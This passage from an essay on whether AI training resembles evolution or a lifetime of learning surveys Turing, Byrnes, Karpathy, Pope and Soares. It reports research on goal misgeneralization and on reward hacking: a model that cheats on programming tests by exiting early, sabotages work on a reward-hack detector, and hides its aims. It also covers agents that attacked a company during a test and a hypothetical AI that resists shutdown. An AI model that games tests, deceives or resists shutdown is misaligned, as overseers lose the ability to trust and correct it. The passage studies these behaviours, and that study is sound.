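*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the argument from evolution to estimating a current war's casualties from the average of past wars. That average may be useful before the war begins, but even poor reports from the war are better evidence. Researchers can now look directly for unintended goals in trained systems.

In 2022 Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gave early demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in new situations but pursued the wrong goal. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the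 end of the level.

The reward had been correct throughout, because the agent got it only for the coin, but reaching the coin and reaching the end had been the same in every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent ignored it less often. This was easy to fix because they already knew which two goals the agent might confuse.

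Another of their games resembles the human taste for sugar more closely. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected more than it could use. Humans likewise still seek out sugar, a habit that was useful to our ancestors because sugar was scarce.

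These agents were small networks trained from scratch, with no concept of a coin beyond the game. Their behavior confirms the modest conclusion but is weak evidence about language models, which start with much knowledge about what people want.

A later study used a language model and tasks from a real company's training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic investigated reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task properly. They proceeded in three steps:

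1. They continued a model's pretraining on text that included descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests. One method makes a programme quit early with a signal that the tests passed.
2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in training Claude, choosing tasks on which these methods worked.
3. They tested the model for other kinds of misconduct that they had not rewarded.

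The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores for other misconduct rose. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its answers, for example by planning to appear safe while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but some misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

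When the researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Their explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding cheating also strengthened other bad traits unless the instructions made cheating legitimate.

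This is stronger evidence than CoinRun that training can produce unintended goals in the kind of system developers sell. It does not show how often ordinary training does so, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks on which they would work. The conversational results support another of the book's claims, that a correction can work where developers apply it and fail elsewhere. The effect of the new instructions is evidence against the idea that such problems must resist correction, though the researchers found this remedy only after finding the problem.

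### Whether pursuing the score fits the argument

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that had attacked an outside company during a test. Its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

Human evolution would be a poor analogy for a system that pursued its score as an end in itself. Fitness is the nearest thing natural selection has to a score, and people mostly do not pursue it. They pursue sex, food and company, which used to go along with fitness. The human counterpart of a score-seeking system would be a man who donates to as many sperm banks as possible in order to have more children. A score-seeking system would want exactly what training rewarded, and the problem would be that the score failed to capture what the developers meant.

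AI systems might plausibly pursue the score even though humans did not evolve to pursue fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, and the effects of their actions on it took generations to appear. A language model has learned about tests and graders from text, and its score in training may depend on what it did minutes earlier. Pope's point about concepts also applies. If training can make a model pursue honesty because it already has that concept, training can make it pursue the score for the same reason.

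A model that cheats by tampering with a programming test may want a high score, or it may have learned only to make tests pass, as the game-playing agent learned to collect keys. Researchers can distinguish these goals only in a situation where they lead to different behaviour, such as one where the model has good reason to believe that passing the test will not affect its score.

In Anthropic's experiment, the model's deceptive answers about its goals fit the argument from evolution better than its cheating does. The researchers rewarded the cheating, so a model whose only goal was to earn points would cheat too. They did not reward the deceptive answers, so the model learned to give them as a by-product of training for something else. But it seems to have learned this through associations in text that people had written, and human evolution offers no close parallel to that.

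## Whether training corresponds to evolution or to a single lifetime of learning

Every human adult is the product of evolution, which shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and of a few decades of learning. Anyone who compares people with trained neural networks has to decide which of these processes corresponds to training. Hubinger and colleagues chose evolution, as did Yudkowsky and Soares. Turing's three identifications imply that training corresponds to a lifetime of learning. They match evolution with the experimenter's trials of one design after another, so the child machine's education corresponds to growing up.

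### The genome as code

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also treats training as the equivalent of growing up in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly human abilities in all areas.) In his example of a programme that learns to play the video game Pac-Man, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for training and running the player, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's behaviour to the trained player's. Evolution has no counterpart because the engineers design the code themselves, which Byrnes calls "intelligent design, not evolution".

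Turing's plan contains nearly the same pairs. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, and Turing expected "an appropriate course of education" to turn the child's brain into an adult's. Byrnes does not name a counterpart for mutation or selection, but he expects engineers to develop learning algorithms by forming hypotheses, testing them and trying again, much as Turing's experimenter would. They disagree mainly about how to describe this process, since Turing saw an obvious connection between a designer's repeated trials and evolution, while Byrnes sees a contrast because the designer understands what he is making.

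In Byrnes's example, the code includes the rule for rewarding the player, so that rule corresponds to part of the genome. Turing instead left the choice of rewards to the teacher.

Byrnes was arguing against a forecast with three parts:

1. People will run an automated search, such as gradient descent, that finds another algorithm.
2. The search will do most of the design work, and people will not understand what it has found.
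3. The algorithm it finds will be the AGI, able to work out new things after the search has stopped.

Human evolution had all three features. For example, a person can work out the answer to a hard question within their own lifetime. Byrnes doubts that the development of AGI will have all three. One of his reasons is that automated search suits algorithms that need little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. A trained image classifier fits this description because it can run thousands of times a second and has to recognise trucks of every shape and colour. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer, but it rests on a few general principles, so he expects people to design it and then use it to find the classifier.

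This describes fairly well how people built language models, since researchers devised both the Transformer and gradient descent. The division of labour has become less clear since 2021, because systems like AlphaEvolve now propose changes to training code. Byrnes also admits that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is an awkward case, because it can in a sense learn from the text in its prompt, and an automated search produced that ability. He doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

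### Pretraining as evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, splits training into an evolutionary part and a lifetime part. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random until something earned a reward. Evolution has given it a good starting point. A network with billions of random weights needs one too, and because developers are not going to rerun evolution, they get it from text on the internet. Reinforcement learning can then build on it.

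In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the same month, Karpathy described an early OpenAI project that tried to train an agent without such a start to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it rarely did anything worth rewarding. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and these agents are far more competent.

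Patel objected that the genome is much too small to list the brain's connections. He argued that evolution therefore supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought Patel was right to object. In his view, pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the machinery for solving problems and picking up patterns. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core".

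If so, only half of pretraining resembles evolution. In pretraining, a model also learns facts that no child is born knowing, such as the names of the kings of France. Karpathy doesn't claim a close match. He thinks developers are building something more like ghosts than animals, because the models learn by imitating what people have written.

### A conversation as a lifetime

Those who compare training to evolution can treat each conversation as a short lifetime, because language models can learn within a conversation. They can use this to answer the objection that evolution, unlike training, produced creatures that go on to learn for themselves. If a user explains an invented word at the start of a conversation, the model can use it correctly later, although none of its weights have changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, after the context window, the stretch of text that a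 model can take into account at once. Patel compared it with human learning, saying that gradient descent produced the ability, as evolution produced ours, but that some other process does the learning itself.

Karpathy was not sure that the other process is so different. He recalled an experiment in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line. A network given (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), for instance, should output 9 when given 4. The researchers found signs in the weights that the network ran something like gradient descent as it processed the pairs.

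Patel also compared how much a model stores per token, or piece of text, in training and in conversation. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion weights has room for about 0.07 bits per token. During a conversation, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than learning, since a token carries at most about 17 bits. But they fit Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy memory of something read long ago and the context window as working memory.

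A model loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. An animal without culture also loses its learning when it dies, so the comparison fits most animals better than it fits people. Karpathy mentions one exception, the text files where some AI agents keep notes. An agent that reads its notes in a later session has a simple form of culture.

The table compares the mappings. Few of these writers name a counterpart for every term, so some entries are inferred from the rest of the comparison.

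| Mapping | Genome | Mutation | Selector | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's three identifications | Structure of the child machine | The experimenter's changes | The experimenter's judgement | Education |
| Byrnes | Code for training and running the system | Engineers' changes to the code | Engineers' tests | Training |
| Hubinger and colleagues | The network's weights | Steps of gradient descent | The loss | The trained network's own planning and action |
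| Yudkowsky and Soares | The network's weights | Steps of gradient descent | Outward results in training | Use after training |
| Karpathy | The weights after pretraining | Steps of gradient descent | Success at predicting text | Reinforcement learning and other later training |
| Patel, on in-context learning | The weights after pretraining | Steps of gradient descent | Success at predicting text | A conversation |

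### Soares's sharp left turn

Whether training is compared to evolution or to a single lifetime of learning affects a forecast that Nate Soares made in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts a "sharp left turn" in AI development, when a system's abilities will start to carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He expects that its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, will not carry over with them.

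Human history is his main precedent. People reached the Moon using abilities that had evolved for other purposes, without first undergoing natural selection for rocket engineering. They also eventually came to understand inclusive fitness, but did not adopt it as a goal.

Soares gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, and these lessons apply almost everywhere. A system with a false belief about bridges will build one that falls down, but no similar failure corrects its goals, because accurate thinking helps with almost any goal. Greater ability may even undo earlier training. Soares imagines a company that has trained an AI to let certain people switch it off. If the system becomes able to plan far ahead, it may work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its other goals.

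Soares says he is stating his view more than arguing for it. He anticipates but does not answer critics' objection that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they invented culture, and that an AI born into an existing culture would have no such advantage.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope made culture the centre of his reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He describes what happens in an animal species without culture:

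1. A generation is born, and its members learn throughout their lives.
2. They die, and everything they learned is lost.
3. Natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation.

Human culture changed the second step by letting people pass on some of what they had learned. To estimate the effect, Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years, this gives

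2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for each update by natural selection. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of this learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Treating one brain update as equal to one generation of selection is a guess, but it could be a thousand times too generous and culture would still be 100 times faster.

On this account, the human jump happened because evolution had been discarding nearly everything that brains learned. Developers lose far less learning, because each step of gradient descent builds on the one before and most of their computation goes into one large run instead of millions of tiny ones. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4 as it did for the final run. He also cites a training method with an outer and an inner loop that used 10 to 40 times as much computation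 on the inner one. Later researchers got about the same results with almost none of the inner computation.

Pope concedes that developers usually train each new model from scratch. But leading models use far more computation than their predecessors, so reusing the old runs would save little. If each run is ten times as large as the last, all the earlier runs together equal a ninth of the newest one.

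His reply is weaker if a conversation is the counterpart of a lifetime, because models then lose what they learn much as animals do. A way to keep that learning could make models improve rapidly. But it would make far less learning available than culture did, at least as measured by computation. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Llama 3's conversations would have to total about 4.5 × 10²² tokens, or more than five trillion for every person alive, to use a billion times as much computation as its training.

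Pope allows that progress could be fast, because AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance because researchers can already run experiments on both.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI, but he finds this explanation of human success incomplete. In a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he argues that people not only pass on ideas but also judge which ones make sense and keep building on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI system that could do this in every field might move further and further beyond human knowledge, whether or not its earlier learning had been wasted.

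When Byrnes wrote the review, AI systems could improve in this way mainly in areas like chess and formal proof, where a computer can check the answers. Progress there is therefore weak evidence about fields such as law or military strategy, where people must judge ideas without a reliable test.

### Unintended goals without evolution

Pope also rejects the human precedent for unintended goals. Developers worry about a network that trains in one setting and then misbehaves in another. Pope thinks ancient and modern people are more like two networks trained separately on different data, because each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. People who love ice cream ate it while their brains were still learning, rather than forming their tastes on the savannah and encountering it later.

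This objection works if the brain is what was trained. If the genome was trained instead, the precedent still holds, because the inherited liking for sugar evolved in one setting and then operated in another. So Pope's argument depends on treating training as equivalent to a lifetime of learning.

Byrnes shows that the worry about goals can apply even then. He imagines a designer called Ev, who creates the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a general learning algorithm and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, finds that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, some are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and others satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

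Suppose a designer, Ev, had written every human drive herself and knew what each was for. She still could not have foreseen what people would do once they had changed their surroundings beyond recognition. Developers who choose an AI system's rewards might likewise be surprised by what it does, even though they, unlike evolution, choose deliberately.

The story illustrates a possibility but adds no evidence, because Byrnes made up the designer and based her surprise on things that really happened to humans. It also leaves out supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch and correct their systems. Byrnes agrees that this makes a big difference, but he remains mostly pessimistic because a system that keeps discovering new things will also keep reaching situations that nobody tested.

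### One model's history under each mapping

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through all the stages that these writers compare with evolution or with a lifetime.

| Stage | Turing and Byrnes | Hubinger and colleagues; Yudkowsky and Soares | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the design | The work of evolution, done by people | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Pretraining | Growing up | Evolution | Evolution |
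| Reinforcement learning | Growing up | Evolution | Growing up |
| A conversation | Adult life | Life | Working memory |

Turing's list fits the research on a model's design very well. OpenAI started from an existing architecture, tried changes on small models, and predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. People proposed the changes and judged them by how well the resulting models learned. The mappings that start with gradient descent assume that the design is already finished.

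Pretraining is harder to classify because it resembles both a lifetime of learning and evolution. It gave a network that started with random weights a great deal of knowledge about the world, as growing up does for a person. It also gave the network its ability to learn from a conversation, and humans owe their ability to learn mainly to evolution.

GPT-4's reinforcement learning looks like the teaching Turing described, because people's judgements of its answers determined which behaviour training would encourage. In one respect, though, it was more like a change to the genome of a whole species than a lesson learned by one child, because it changed the weights used in every later conversation.

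Conversations did not change GPT-4's weights. On Byrnes's mapping, which treats training as a lifetime of learning, the trained model was therefore like an adult who can no longer form lasting memories. If each conversation is treated as a lifetime instead, the model started each one like a newborn animal, except that it could already use several languages.

None of the mappings fits every stage, so a forecast based on only one of them is unreliable. If training as a whole corresponds to evolution, human history is a precedent for unintended goals. It is also a precedent for sudden gains, but only if models become much better at learning while in use and at keeping what they learn.

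If training corresponds to growing up, the history of inclusive fitness is no longer relevant, and the better human evidence is how inborn drives and upbringing together shape an adult's values. That evidence is mixed, since many children adopt much of what their parents teach them and some reject it. Training could still produce unintended goals, because developers can choose the wrong rewards. A better learning algorithm could cause a sudden gain in ability, but the arrival of culture probably could not, because language models already learn from a vast amount of human writing.

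Karpathy's split further weakens the fitness precedent. A pretrained model gets its first tendencies by imitating people, whom evolution and upbringing have already shaped, rather than by competing to leave offspring. Later rewards can still push it in an unwanted direction. His mapping does allow for one kind of sudden gain, which he has seen himself. Reinforcement learning that fails from random weights can succeed after pretraining.

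### Whether the later writers took the comparison from Turing

Karpathy comes closest to citing Turing. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, he writes that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, "evokes" Turing's idea of a child machine. He was responding to *Richard Sutton*, an interview that Patel published in September 2025. Sutton never uses the term "child machine" in the interview, but he does quote Turing as wanting "a machine that can learn from experience", a phrase from Turing's 1947 talk, not the 1950 paper. Karpathy does not connect his own remark about evolution with Turing's three identifications.

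Sutton's ideal also differs from Turing's child machine, which is taught like a pupil at school. Sutton wants a system that acts, sees what happens and keeps learning throughout its life. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. He told Patel that "squirrels don't go to school", and he regards formal schooling as an exception that theories of learning should not rely on.

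Soares's 2022 essay and Pope's reply do not mention Turing, and neither does Byrnes when he introduces his genome-as-code analogy. Byrnes's pairs closely resemble Turing's, but this is weak evidence of influence. Genes are in place before an animal learns, just as code is in place before a network trains, so anyone who knows both facts could make the comparison independently. People in this area have often had the same idea separately, as seems to have happened with the idea of evolution on a computer.

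There is even less reason to think that Hubinger and colleagues or Yudkowsky and Soares borrowed from Turing, because they compare evolution to the training of a single network, which none of his three identifications covers. The closest passage in his paper is his brief remark about learning as a random search.

Turing's influence is easier to see in robotics. Proudfoot describes present-day researchers who hope to build a machine that can point, smile and recognise its carer's face as an infant does, and she treats their robots as successors to Turing's child machine. These researchers share his plan to start with a childlike machine, but that plan does not depend on his comparison with evolution.
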